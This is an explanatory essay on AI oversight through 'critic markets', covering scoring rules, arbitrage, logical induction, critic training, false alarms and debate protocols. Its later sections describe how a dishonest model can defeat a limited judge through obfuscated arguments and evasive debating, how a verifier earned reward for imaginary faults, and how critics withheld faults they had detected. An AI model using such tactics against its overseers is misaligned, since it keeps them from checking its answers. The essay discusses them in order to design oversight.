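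The proof is easiest to picture with the Brier score. The model's two answers about the bridge can be plotted as a point, with the probability of failure on one axis and of no failure on the other. The truth is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and coherent answers lie on the line between them. The Brier penalty is the squared distance from the model's point to the truth. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either possible truth, 0.52, is the squared distance to the line, 0.02, plus the squared distance from there to the truth, 0.50. Moving the answers to (0.5, 0.5) therefore lowers the penalty by exactly 0.02, whether or not the bridge fails.

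With other rules, the saving may depend on the outcome, but it never falls below a fixed amount. Predd and colleagues use the example of an event given a probability of 0.95 and a broader event given only 0.55. Suppose the first event is that the bridge collapses within ten years, and the second is that it collapses within fifty. The nearest coherent answers are 0.75 for both. The repair saves 0.08 if the bridge collapses within ten years, 0.08 if it lasts for fifty, and 0.48 if it collapses in between. Overseers could pay a critic 0.08 on the day of the claim, and the other 0.40 only if the bridge later collapsed between ten and fifty years.

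*Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (Kroer, Dudík and colleagues, 2016) shows that the largest guaranteed profit equals the distance from the current prices to the nearest coherent ones, using the distance measure that matches the market's scoring rule. For the logarithmic rule, the 0.041 in the bridge example is therefore both the critic's profit and an amount by which the model could have improved its score without learning anything about bridges. A model that answers 1% and 99% owes nothing under this rule because its answers are coherent, even if the bridge falls the next day.

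Paleka and colleagues define their metric for any proper scoring rule, so overseers can choose which rule to use. The table compares the logarithmic and Brier versions with Andrews and Sarkar's fixed-price measure.

| Answers on P and not-P | Sum | Fixed prices, per unit staked | Logarithmic rule | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.100 | 0.041 | 0.020 |
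| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.050 | 0.057 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.490 | 3.229 | 0.480 |

Only the logarithmic rule pays more for the third pair than for the first, which makes it attractive when small risks matter. But its payments have no upper limit, while the Brier version never pays more than 0.50 for a pair. If a model answered 100% to both questions, the logarithmic payment would be infinite, and language models often round to 0% or 100%. Overseers could raise answers below 1% to 1% and lower answers above 99% to 99%, which would limit the payment on a pair to 3.23, but critics would then earn nothing for contradictions among very small risks.

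### Who pays, and for which questions

Hanson's markets need a patron who accepts a loss in exchange for information. In a critic market the overseers take that role, because the overseen model has no money, though they can penalise it in training. If the critics are models in training, their reward may be only a number, and the real expense is the computing power they use to search for contradictions. The judge also costs money. Hossain and colleagues would pay for theirs with trading fees, topped up by the deposits of people who unsuccessfully dispute its decisions.

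The usual limit of β log n assumes that all outcomes open at equal prices. In a critic market, the opening price is the overseen model's answer. If the model gives the bridge a 1% chance of failing and it fails, critics who had pushed the price of failure towards 100% could collect up to 4.6β, compared with 0.69β if the prices had started equal. Hanson shows that patrons minimise their expected cost by opening the market at their own beliefs, but overseers with good beliefs about the bridge would not need the model. Paying only the guaranteed part of each profit removes this risk, because the payment no longer depends on whether the bridge fails.

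Moving the prices after every successful claim also limits the guaranteed payments to all critics together to at most V for the full set of answers, because one critic could have made all the trades in succession and been sure of at least the same sum. Suppose a model answers three paraphrases of a question with 50%, 60% and 70%. If overseers judged each pair on the original answers, the three claims would cost them 0.064 in total, but with moving prices the critics can share at most 0.043.

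The parameter β lets overseers pay more for the questions they care about. According to the LessWrong essay *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a trader who learns something relevant can expect to earn β times the uncertainty it removes, so β is the price of information about that question and should reflect the question's importance. With β = 100 for the bridge's safety and β = 1 for the colour of its paint, a gap between 50% and 60% on safety pays 1.02, while two 60% answers about paint pay 0.04. A critic with limited computing power will therefore search the safety answers first.

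Weighting matters most for rare disasters. Suppose a model puts the chance of failure at 0.1% in one session and the chance of no failure at 99% in another, which implies a 1% chance of failure. The two estimates of the danger differ by a factor of ten, but V is only 0.0047, less than half the threshold that Paleka and colleagues use. Overseers who applied that threshold before weighting the question would discard the claim, although it would pay 0.47 with β = 100.

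The essay also suggests lowering β once important information becomes public, since the overseers no longer need to buy it. In Hossain and colleagues' market, β falls as good evidence accumulates, and whoever submits the evidence is paid even if they don't change the price. If the price is 50% and new evidence lowers β from 10 to 8, the contributor earns 1.39. At a price of 99%, the expected payment is only 0.11, because little uncertainty is left. Applied to critics, this would reward submitting documents that help explain a contradiction, as well as finding the contradiction itself.

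### Duplicates and first finders

Moving prices also deal with exact duplicates, since once the first critic has brought the two bridge answers to 50%, a second critic who files the same claim can't profit. Rewording is harder to handle. A critic could write ten versions of the question and ten denials, get 60% for each and collect 0.041 ten times. Treating the twenty answers as one large contradiction would not help, because it would pay the same 0.41 in total. Overseers would have to recognise that all the versions are the same question and divide its β among them. Hossain and colleagues' language-model judge makes a similar judgement about evidence, giving no credit for a submission that repeats the meaning of an earlier one.

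Companies have faced this problem for years with *bug bounties*, payments to outsiders who report security flaws. Rewards usually rise with the severity of the flaw. According to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022), 30% to 40% of reports are duplicates. Researchers may spend weeks on a flaw and earn nothing because someone else reported it first, so they hurry to new programmes where the bugs are easier and the rewards higher. Critics paid only for being first would have the same reason to collect simple negation errors from each new batch of answers and skip the difficult combinations.

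Splitting the reward among everyone who finds a contradiction would make hard searches less risky. It would also encourage critics to file the same claim under several names, which an AI system can do with almost no effort. Another remedy is to let the reward grow until someone claims it. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) describes a proposal by Andy Ozment in which the bounty for a bug starts low, rises steadily and goes to the first person who reports it. Easy contradictions would then earn small rewards, and hard ones would eventually earn enough to justify the search. A critic who has already found a contradiction could wait for a larger reward, but a rival might claim it first. If there is only one capable critic, it could wait without that risk.

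### Many small contradictions and one serious one

Both scoring-rule versions favour large contradictions, since doubling a small gap roughly quadruples the payment. Under the logarithmic rule, ten pairs that each miss 100% by two points pay about 0.004 in total, while one pair that misses it by twenty points, like the bridge pair, pays 0.041. Under fixed prices with a stake of one unit on each pair, the ten small gaps together would pay as much as the large one.

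Small gaps can still be worth claiming if a critic uses a program to generate questions in bulk. Answers of 50% and 51% give a V of about 0.0001, so about 400 such pairs earn as much as the bridge pair, and many of these gaps may be due to chance. A minimum size excludes them if overseers apply it after weighting. Overseers could also limit how many claims they pay each critic for in each round, so that every trivial claim takes the place of a better one.

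As Agarwal and colleagues point out, looking for errors pays less as the overseen model improves. Overseers could offset this by raising the payments, but that takes a bigger budget. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes planting artificial bugs alongside the real ones, so that searchers have a better chance of a reward. In its mathematical model, a single planted bug is enough to get the benefit, which is especially valuable when the bounty budget is too small. The result is theoretical, and AI critics may respond to rewards differently from the searchers it describes.

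### Why the search is hard

Working out a contradiction between two answers takes one line of arithmetic, but the critic's best opportunities may involve dozens of linked answers. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) gives a small example. A doctor believes that every patient with a certain disease has at least two of three genes. Surveys find each gene in 60% of patients. If the doctor is right, patients have at least 2 of the genes on average, but the surveys imply an average of 1.8. The conflict appears only when all three genes are considered together.

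To test a set of answers in general, a critic must find out whether any assignment of probabilities to the possible states of the world reproduces them. With n yes-or-no statements there can be 2ⁿ states, so 50 statements allow more than a quadrillion. Finger explains why the problem is NP-complete. If k answers are coherent, some assignment that gives positive probability to at most k + 1 states proves it, and anyone can check that assignment quickly, but finding it is hard. In the special case where every answer is 100%, the problem is to decide whether a set of logical formulas can all be true, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Unless P equals NP, no method can be fast on every set of answers.

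Overseers might instead hope to prevent arbitrage by replacing the separate markets with a single one that covers every combination of outcomes. Chen and colleagues note that at a racetrack, a bet on a horse to win does not change the odds of that horse finishing in the top two, though logically it should. A combined market would adjust both. Hanson shows that under the logarithmic rule, such a market costs the patron no more than separate ones. Under this rule, a conditional bet also does not change the price of its condition, so a bet that the match is off if it rains would leave the price of rain unchanged.

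The obstacle is computing the prices. Chen and colleagues prove that this is *#P-hard*, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the ways to satisfy a logical formula, when even finding one may be difficult. The result holds even if traders may bet only on statements of the form "A or B", or on a given horse finishing in a given position. Changing the pricing formula may not help, because *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the hardness result to a wider class of market makers.

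These results concern the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. Kroer and colleagues used data from a play-money market on the 2010 American college basketball tournament, which had 63 games and so 2⁶³ possible results. The market had about 88,000 trades on 5,000 contracts. The researchers described the possible results with linear rules and used a standard optimisation program to look for arbitrage. One rule was that Duke and Cornell could not both win five games, because they would have met in the fifth round. When the program was fast enough to find the nearest coherent prices, the forecasts were more accurate than those from a quicker method that removed only some of the arbitrage. Even when the program was too slow, it helped to work out which contracts the finished games had already decided.

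Critics could work in the same order, trying quick checks first and running the optimisation program only on the groups of answers that pass them. They would also have to turn ordinary language into logical rules, which the basketball researchers could do by hand. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) used a language model for a similar task, identifying which pairs of markets on the betting site Polymarket depended on each other, based on their descriptions. The researchers then searched past orders for arbitrage between those markets.

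Since overseers cannot expect to compute V for all the answers, they can pay each critic the V of the answers in the critic's claim. This never exceeds V for the full set, because adding answers to a set cannot reduce the profit available from it. But large claims are hard to verify. A critic who presents bets on 60 linked answers must show that the bets make money in every possible state of the world, and checking this can be NP-hard. Overseers could ask critics to cut each claim to the fewest answers that still conflict, or to supply a proof that a simple program can check.

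## Finding contradictions and training critics

Overseers can demand that no critic with limited computing power be able to keep making money from contradictions in the overseen model's answers. This is more realistic than demanding that the answers contain no contradictions at all. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) states this demand exactly and proves that a computer program can meet it. The program is far too slow to use, but it shows what a market of critics could achieve in principle.

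### A market that no fast trader can beat

The theory is about mathematics, where people can be unsure of a statement because nobody has worked it out yet. Every day, a reasoner sets prices for mathematical statements, as in a prediction market where each share pays $1 if its statement is true. Meanwhile, a separate process publishes a growing list of proved statements.

The traders are programs that see all the prices so far and decide what to buy and sell each day. A trader is *efficient* if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its wealth is often uncertain because the proofs may not have settled its bets yet. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore calculate the value of its cash and shares under every assignment of true and false that fits the proofs released so far. A trader *exploits* the market if the lowest of these values never drops below some fixed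 level while the highest grows without limit. Prices meet the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits them.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day has spent $5 after ten days. If the proof comes out on day ten, those shares are worth $10, and the trader exploits the market by making a certain profit of 50 cents on every later share.

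Traders can also profit from statements that no proof ever settles. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in each of two statements, one at 20 cents a share and the other at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once someone proves that at least one statement is true, the shares are together worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which one. The critic profits from the two bridge answers in the same way.

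The limit on losses rules out traders who win only by taking ever larger risks, for example by making a profit on 10 shares, then on 100, then on 1,000. To build prices that meet the criterion, a program gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that could take the trader's losses over it. The program then combines all the efficient traders into one large firm, in which traders further down the list carry less weight. On day n, it searches for prices at which the firm can gain no more than 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1, the firm can never gain more than $1 in total. The budgets cap what the other traders can lose, so if any one trader gained without limit, the firm would too.

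Such prices exist only if traders change their orders gradually as prices change. A trader who bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above could leave the market with no price at which buying and selling balance.

### What the criterion guarantees

The criterion has many consequences, and the usual way to prove one is to describe a trader who would get rich if it were false. For example, the price of every statement converges. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high price. The prices also become coherent in the limit: they approach 1 for statements with a proof and 0 for statements with a disproof, and the prices of related statements come to obey the laws of probability. Otherwise a trader could repeat the same arbitrage every day.

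Prices can also become accurate before proofs are found. If a fast program can write out an endless series of provable statements, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if its proof takes far longer than n days to appear. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. Each finished run confirms the pattern, and the prices eventually reflect it for new inputs long before those runs finish.

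However, the theory guarantees little about any particular day. The researchers describe the running time as "abysmal" and prove that no computable formula can give the time a provable statement's price takes to get close to 1. With such a formula, you could determine whether any statement is provable by checking whether its price rose in time, but no program can determine this for every statement. Overseers therefore can't use the theory to work out how many contradictions remain after a given amount of searching. They also can't direct the program towards one question, as they can direct critics by raising β.

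The guarantees also depend on the stream of proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the stream could include other facts, such as the contents of a webcam image, but something has to supply them. If the stream contained only proofs, even an ideal market could settle on coherent but badly wrong prices for the bridge.

### Learning from planted bugs

The program in the theory gets its traders by enumerating every efficient program. A working market needs critics that already search well, which developers can get by training language models. But to reward a critic for finding errors, someone has to know where the errors are.

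To train CriticGPT, the code critic in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, OpenAI in 2024 had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the same code, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, was trained to write critiques that the second model scored highly. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, probably because contractors disagreed more often about which critique was better.

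Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of other contractors more than 80% of the time for planted bugs, but only 63% of the time for errors ChatGPT made on its own. Results on planted errors may therefore overstate how well a critic does on real ones.

The researchers also tried the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave such a low rating only 6% of the time. This comparison is an imperfect measure of the critic's skill, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, and the critiques may have swayed the people who read them.

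CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones and trivial complaints. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and adding a bonus for each passage a critique highlighted, but they did not know which balance was best. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer.

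*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a later OpenAI code reviewer. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI tuned it to raise fewer false alarms even if it missed more bugs. It was checking more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company, and OpenAI's own programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. That percentage is only a rough guide to how often the reviewer was right, since programmers may ignore good comments or follow bad ones.

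Developers could plant contradictions in much the same way, by changing one sentence in a consistent set of answers. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) describes an easier method, which uses simple rules to insert four kinds of error into answers about tables and then trains a small critic on the results. Developers don't need to plant errors in claims that can be checked with arithmetic.

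### Checking the faults that critics report

A critic can be right that an answer is wrong and still give a false reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek noticed that its training encouraged this in a verifier for mathematical proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the verifier lists the faults in a proof and then scores it 1 if it is sound, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and an expert's. If both gave a proof 0.5, the verifier earned the full reward, even if every fault it listed was imaginary.

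The researchers therefore trained a second verifier to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. It learned from mathematicians' grades of the first verifier's reports. For a report in the required format, the reward then became:

reward = accuracy of the score × quality of the report

A report rated 0 for quality now gets no reward, however accurate its score. On proofs set aside for testing, the reports' average quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The real improvement may be smaller, because the second verifier rated the quality and the first verifier had been trained to get high ratings from that same verifier.

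Shao and colleagues found that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, which let them automate labelling new proofs. The verifier writes several reports on each proof, and the second verifier checks each reported fault several times and takes the majority result. If enough of the reports with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced all human labelling. Overseers could use the same steps for contradictions in prose, such as the one about corrosion, if they had enough expert judgements to train the second verifier.

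The project also gives a reason to use separate critics. When the researchers prompted the model that wrote the proofs to check its own work, it tended to call a proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws.

*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) extends the idea of checking critiques to models that look for faults in images, and reports better results when the verifier draws a box around a fault than when it describes the fault in words. A critic market could similarly require critics to quote the exact answers that conflict. In *EnGRICH* (2026), a model trained on human critiques lists the points that a good critique should cover, and another model checks which of these points the critic has made. This rewards thoroughness, but the human critiques become less reliable as the answers get harder for people to judge.

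Other methods need a known answer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique only if it is relevant and leads a stronger model to the correct answer. *ExecuCritic* (2026) bases its code critic's rewards on test results, and its developers saw no sign of the critic gaming the rewards. Overseers have no such tests for most contradictions in prose.

A second check also works better if the checker hasn't seen earlier drafts. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), AI critics reviewed attempts at open mathematical problems. One critic that had seen earlier drafts accepted seven versions of an incomplete proof, while one that hadn't seen them rejected all seven. Critics still made mistakes. One accepted a proof that relied on an unsupported claim. On another problem, the critic rejected every version, although human referees judged the solution correct apart from minor revisions.

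### Rare contradictions, frequent false alarms

If contradictions are rare, even an accurate critic can be wrong in most of its claims. Suppose 2% of 1,000 answers contain a contradiction, and a critic catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 18 of the 20 answers with a contradiction and 49 of the 980 without one, so 18 of its 67 claims, or 27%, are right. To be right in three-quarters of its claims, it would have to reduce its false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.6%. If the stronger model improves until only 0.5% of its answers contain a contradiction, the original critic will be right in 8% of its claims.

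Training on planted errors can hide this problem. If half the training answers contain a contradiction, 95% of the same critic's claims are correct. A critic that learned how confident to be from those answers would be far too confident about real answers.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Its AI evaluators raised 4,002 flags on a set of test cases, and only 24 (0.6%) were right. The team then ran many of the evaluators several times and raised a flag only if every run found a fault. It also chose the best model for each kind of fault and rewrote the instructions to count only clear, serious faults. The number of flags fell to 88, of which 43 (49%) were right. The new system caught all 570 failures the team had created to test it, but these were deliberately obvious, so it may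 still miss subtler ones.

Repeating a check helps most if the errors are independent. Suppose the critic in the example ran twice with independent errors and filed only the claims that both runs supported. It would catch 81% of the contradictions and wrongly flag 0.25% of the other answers, so 87% of its claims would be right. In practice, two runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

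Suppressing false alarms can also remove real findings. In *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (2026), an AI agent used a critic's reports of likely false alarms to improve programs that scan code for security flaws. Of the 665 findings the agent removed in response to these reports, 97 were real vulnerabilities.

### When a claim is worth filing

Overseers can discourage weak claims by charging for them. Suppose a critic gains 1 if the judge upholds its claim, loses s if the judge rejects it, and gets nothing for staying silent. If p is the chance that the judge upholds the claim, the expected gain is:

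p × 1 − (1 − p) × s

This is positive only if:

p > s / (1 + s)

The table applies this filing rule to different penalties. The last column shows the average result per claim if the critic in the example files all 67 of its claims.

| Penalty s | File only if p is above | Average result per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | +0.09 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.46 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.93 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.31 |

With a penalty of 1, the critic would lose by filing every claim but could still gain by filing only those it is most sure of.

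*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same algebra to discourage models from guessing. To make a model answer only if its confidence is above t, the examiner deducts t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. The paper gives the penalty for 75% confidence as 2, but *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects it to 3, as in the table.

The penalty for a rejected claim has to vary with the payment at stake. When β is 1, the payment for the two 60% answers about the bridge is only 0.041, so with a flat penalty of 1, a critic would have to be 96% sure before filing the claim. When β is 100, the payment is about 4.1, and the critic would need to be only 20% sure. Overseers can keep this threshold the same at any payment size by charging s times the payment the critic claims, which also discourages critics from exaggerating.

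The right value of s depends on how much a false claim harms the overseers and how much a true one helps them. If a false claim does a tenth as much harm as a confirmed contradiction does good, s should be 0.1, and critics should file any claim with more than a 9% chance of success. The penalty should therefore be small for questions about whether the bridge will stand, even if the judge has to reject many claims, and larger for questions about paint.

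The rule assumes that critics know how likely they are to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a similar scoring rule gives a model a reason to stay silent when unsure, but doesn't ensure that it knows its chances of being right. A model may also fail to act on its confidence. When the experiments in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt, the models' stated confidence changed little, but they still failed to abstain when they should have. Developers may therefore have to build the penalty into the training reward, not just state it in a critic's instructions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that training with one fixed penalty teaches only one threshold, so a market with several values of s would need critics trained on a range of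 them.

### Silence and noise in training

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small language models to judge short Python programs, half of which had bugs. A model could call a program buggy and give an input that made it fail, and a checker tested the claim. The model could instead call the program correct and earn a smaller reward without a check. This matches the filing rule with s added to every payment, so that silence earns s, an upheld claim earns 1 + s, and a rejected claim earns nothing.

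One of the models, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, gave a valid failing input in 73.5% of its attempts before this training. Under the filing rule, it should keep reporting bugs if s is below about 2.8. The table shows the experiments' rewards as values of s, with one training run for each value.

| Penalty s | What happened to the model |
|---|---|
| 3.4 | It almost stopped reporting bugs |
| 1.4 | Its bug reports fell nearly to zero, then began to recover |
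| 0.6 | It called 79% of correct programs correct, compared with 80% before |
| 0.3 | It called only 45% of correct programs correct |

With the lowest penalty, the model flagged 93% of the buggy programs but also more than half of the correct ones. A second model showed a similar pattern. The filing rule predicted fairly well the point at which the first model would stop flagging programs, but it did not predict that too small a penalty would make the model flag correct ones.

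The difference arises because the rule treats each claim separately, while training changes the model's general tendency to make claims. Training on correct programs teaches the model to answer "correct", which also makes it less likely to report bugs in buggy programs. A large reward for finding bugs makes it more likely to call correct programs buggy. After ten steps of training on only buggy programs, the model reported 92% of the bugs, compared with 26% when correct programs were included. After 30 steps on only buggy programs, it called every correct program buggy.

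Bottman and Oblomkov's formula suggests that the critic would have a much stronger incentive to stay silent if only 2% of the training answers contained contradictions. Developers therefore have a reason to plant extra ones, but they must then correct the critic's confidence before using the critic on real answers.

They could also start with a small penalty and raise it as the critic improves. Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on puzzles about whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. In three runs, models that first trained under generous rewards still identified at least 67% of the conclusions that did not follow after the rewards became less generous. Models trained under the less generous rewards from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, and recovered only partly.

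A critic that reports no fault may still have detected one. In ten puzzle models that had almost stopped reporting when a conclusion did not follow, a simple classifier trained on the original model's internal activity could still distinguish those puzzles from ones whose conclusion did follow. Critics might therefore withhold faults they have detected because of their rewards, even without agreeing among themselves to do so.

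Critics also need feedback that depends on whether their claims are true. In a control experiment, the researchers rewarded claims at random, at the same average rate as the checker did at the start. They compared nine pairs of runs in which the rewards favoured silence. Five of the nine models with a real checker learned to make better claims quickly enough to keep reporting, but all nine with random rewards stopped reporting. A judge who upholds false claims and rejects true ones would therefore waste money and make it harder for critics to learn which claims are sound.

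## Settling claims that need a judge

The overseen model cannot dispute that two probabilities fail to add up, but it can usually argue that two sentences are consistent, as with the corrosion answers. A judge who may know little about steel then has to decide whether the sentences conflict.

### One dispute, from claim to ruling

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes experiments at OpenAI in 2019 in which people debated physics puzzles in front of judges who could not solve them. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. One puzzle asked whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Free-form argument worked badly, even with able judges who spent about an hour on a debate. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered attention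 away from weak points.

The researchers therefore wrote stricter rules. Each side supports its position with two to four short claims and lists objections to the other side's claims. The other side either concedes an objection or challenges it. The next round covers only one challenged objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the dispute.

Suppose the critic claims that the corrosion answers conflict, because nobody orders frequent inspections for something that will not happen. The model replies that the inspections are just a cheap precaution. The critic objects that the second answer justifies them by predicting that road salt will eat into the joints. The model responds that its first answer was about the main beams alone. The next round is then only about whether "the steel" in the first answer included the joints, which a judge can decide without knowing any metallurgy.

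But the first answer may not make this clear, and the model can then pick whichever reading helps its case. Barnes and colleagues kept running into this problem and addressed it with *cross-examination*, in which a debater may question a copy of its opponent from the point when the opponent made the disputed statement. Overseers can create this copy of an AI model by reloading the session up to that point. The copy has not seen the later argument, so it can't tailor its answers to it.

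The critic asks a copy from the first session whether its statement covered the joints, and the copy says yes. The critic then asks copies from both sessions for the chance that, without repairs, corrosion will take more than a millimetre off the joints in 50 years. One says 2% and the other 60%. The judge upholds the claim. The dispute is now between two probabilities for the same event, so the logarithmic rule can score it, giving 0.61 with β = 1. If the first copy had said it meant only the beams, the critic would have received the penalty for a rejected claim.

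Cross-examination is thus a direct way to find contradictions as well as settle them. A dishonest model must either fix every detail of its story in advance, which gives the critic a definite error to attack, or risk its copies giving different answers. The 2019 rules let a debater ask a question about ten times and show the judge only the most useful reply. In a critic market, this would favor critics too much, because a copy that makes a careless slip in 5% of its replies has about a 40% chance of at least one slip in ten. Overseers should therefore show the judge all ten replies.

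### How far a limited judge can reach

Much of the interest in debate comes from a theoretical result in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) about a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation. Given a proposed proof and no debate, this judge can settle questions in the class *NP*, where a "yes" has a proof short enough to check. By watching two debaters who play optimally, the same judge can settle any question in *PSPACE*, the class of questions a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

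For example, suppose one debater claims that White can force a win from some position in a board game. A full proof would have to cover every reply Black could make at each turn, which gives more lines of play than anyone could list. Instead, the debater who made the claim plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge only has to see who wins that one game. If the claim is true, a perfect White player will win whatever Black does, and if it is false, a perfect Black player will refute it.

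Narrowing a dispute also shrinks the part of an argument that the judge must check. If each round halves the disputed part, 20 rounds reduce a million steps to one. According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination lets the judge settle questions in the larger class *NEXP*, including some whose proofs are too long for anyone to write out. The judge can probe such a proof by asking separate copies of the model about different parts of it, because copies that can't confer will agree only if they answer from the same proof.

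All of this assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In the chess-like game, a debater who knows that White is winning but can't find the moves will lose.

### Arguments too large to fault

The project ran into this problem a year later, in 2020. In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know contains an error, although neither can find it. They called this kind of argument an *obfuscated argument*.

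Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number built by multiplying two primes. An efficient test shows that the number is not prime, but no known efficient method finds its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime can pick a number X and claim that there are no prime factors below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to identify the false claim each time the debate narrows the range.

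The trick also works outside number theory. Someone defending a false conclusion F can choose a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then argue for both A and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these claims must be false, and which one depends on whether A is true. Splitting both claims in the same way gives four, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. Barnes and Christiano wrote that they could construct arguments like this for all the physics questions they were studying.

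A model caught in a contradiction has good reason to hide an error in a long argument. Suppose it explains away its contradictory answers about corrosion with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of them wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the error, and must check 950 for a 95% chance. The critic can say only that there must be an error somewhere, and a critic with no case could say the same about a sound argument.

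Under the 2019 rules, an argument stands if the opponent can't find a flaw in it, which favours the model here. Overseers could reverse this by requiring any model with two conflicting answers to reconcile them in, say, 200 words or lose. That would remove most obfuscation, but it would also punish models whose answers are consistent for reasons that take longer to explain. Some honest arguments are also long and fragile. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano examined, the two sides' largest disagreement over a final claim was that one put it at about 100% and the other at 96%, and they doubted that judges could be certain enough to tell the two apart.

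### Two replies

Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*) avoids the problem by requiring the debaters to write out the complete argument in steps that a human could judge, instead of splitting claims into ever smaller ones. An honest debater can then win with a modest amount of computation, even if its opponent has far more. The drawback is that the complete argument can be long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a model may reach an answer by a short route of its own when the version that people can follow is too long for it to produce.

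*Prover-estimator debate* keeps the splitting but changes who has to find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a prover who breaks a claim into subclaims and an estimator who only has to give their probabilities. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the subject of the next round, and at the bottom a human judges the last one directly. If the estimator's probability for it is p, the prover who called it too low receives:

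result − p, where the result is 1 if the judge finds the subclaim true and 0 if not

The estimator loses the same amount. If the prover called p too high, the signs reverse. Earlier rounds have no human verdict, so the protocol compares the estimator's probability for a claim with what its probabilities for the subclaims imply.

An obfuscated argument might have ten subclaims, one of them false, with nobody knowing which. The estimator gives each a 90% probability of being true. If the prover picks one at random and objects that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so on average it gains nothing by objecting. The estimator can therefore rate the whole argument as wrong without finding the error.

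The difficulty moves to honest provers. When all ten subclaims are true, an estimator can still give each a 90% probability and claim that one of them must be false. Each probability is only slightly off, but together they undermine the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. An argument that needs all ten subclaims to be true has ρ = 10. For an argument that rests on many pieces of evidence, ρ can be small. If two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the favourable studies keep their majority until a quarter of them turn out to be flawed, which gives ρ = 4.

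Payments grow by a factor of ρ with each level down, so a small error near the bottom can outweigh larger false statements above it. With d levels of splitting, an honest prover with a stable argument can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. If no stable argument exists, the prover may lose even when it is right, though the estimator can still defeat false arguments. In a critic market, a model could therefore sometimes pay for a contradiction that it had explained correctly.

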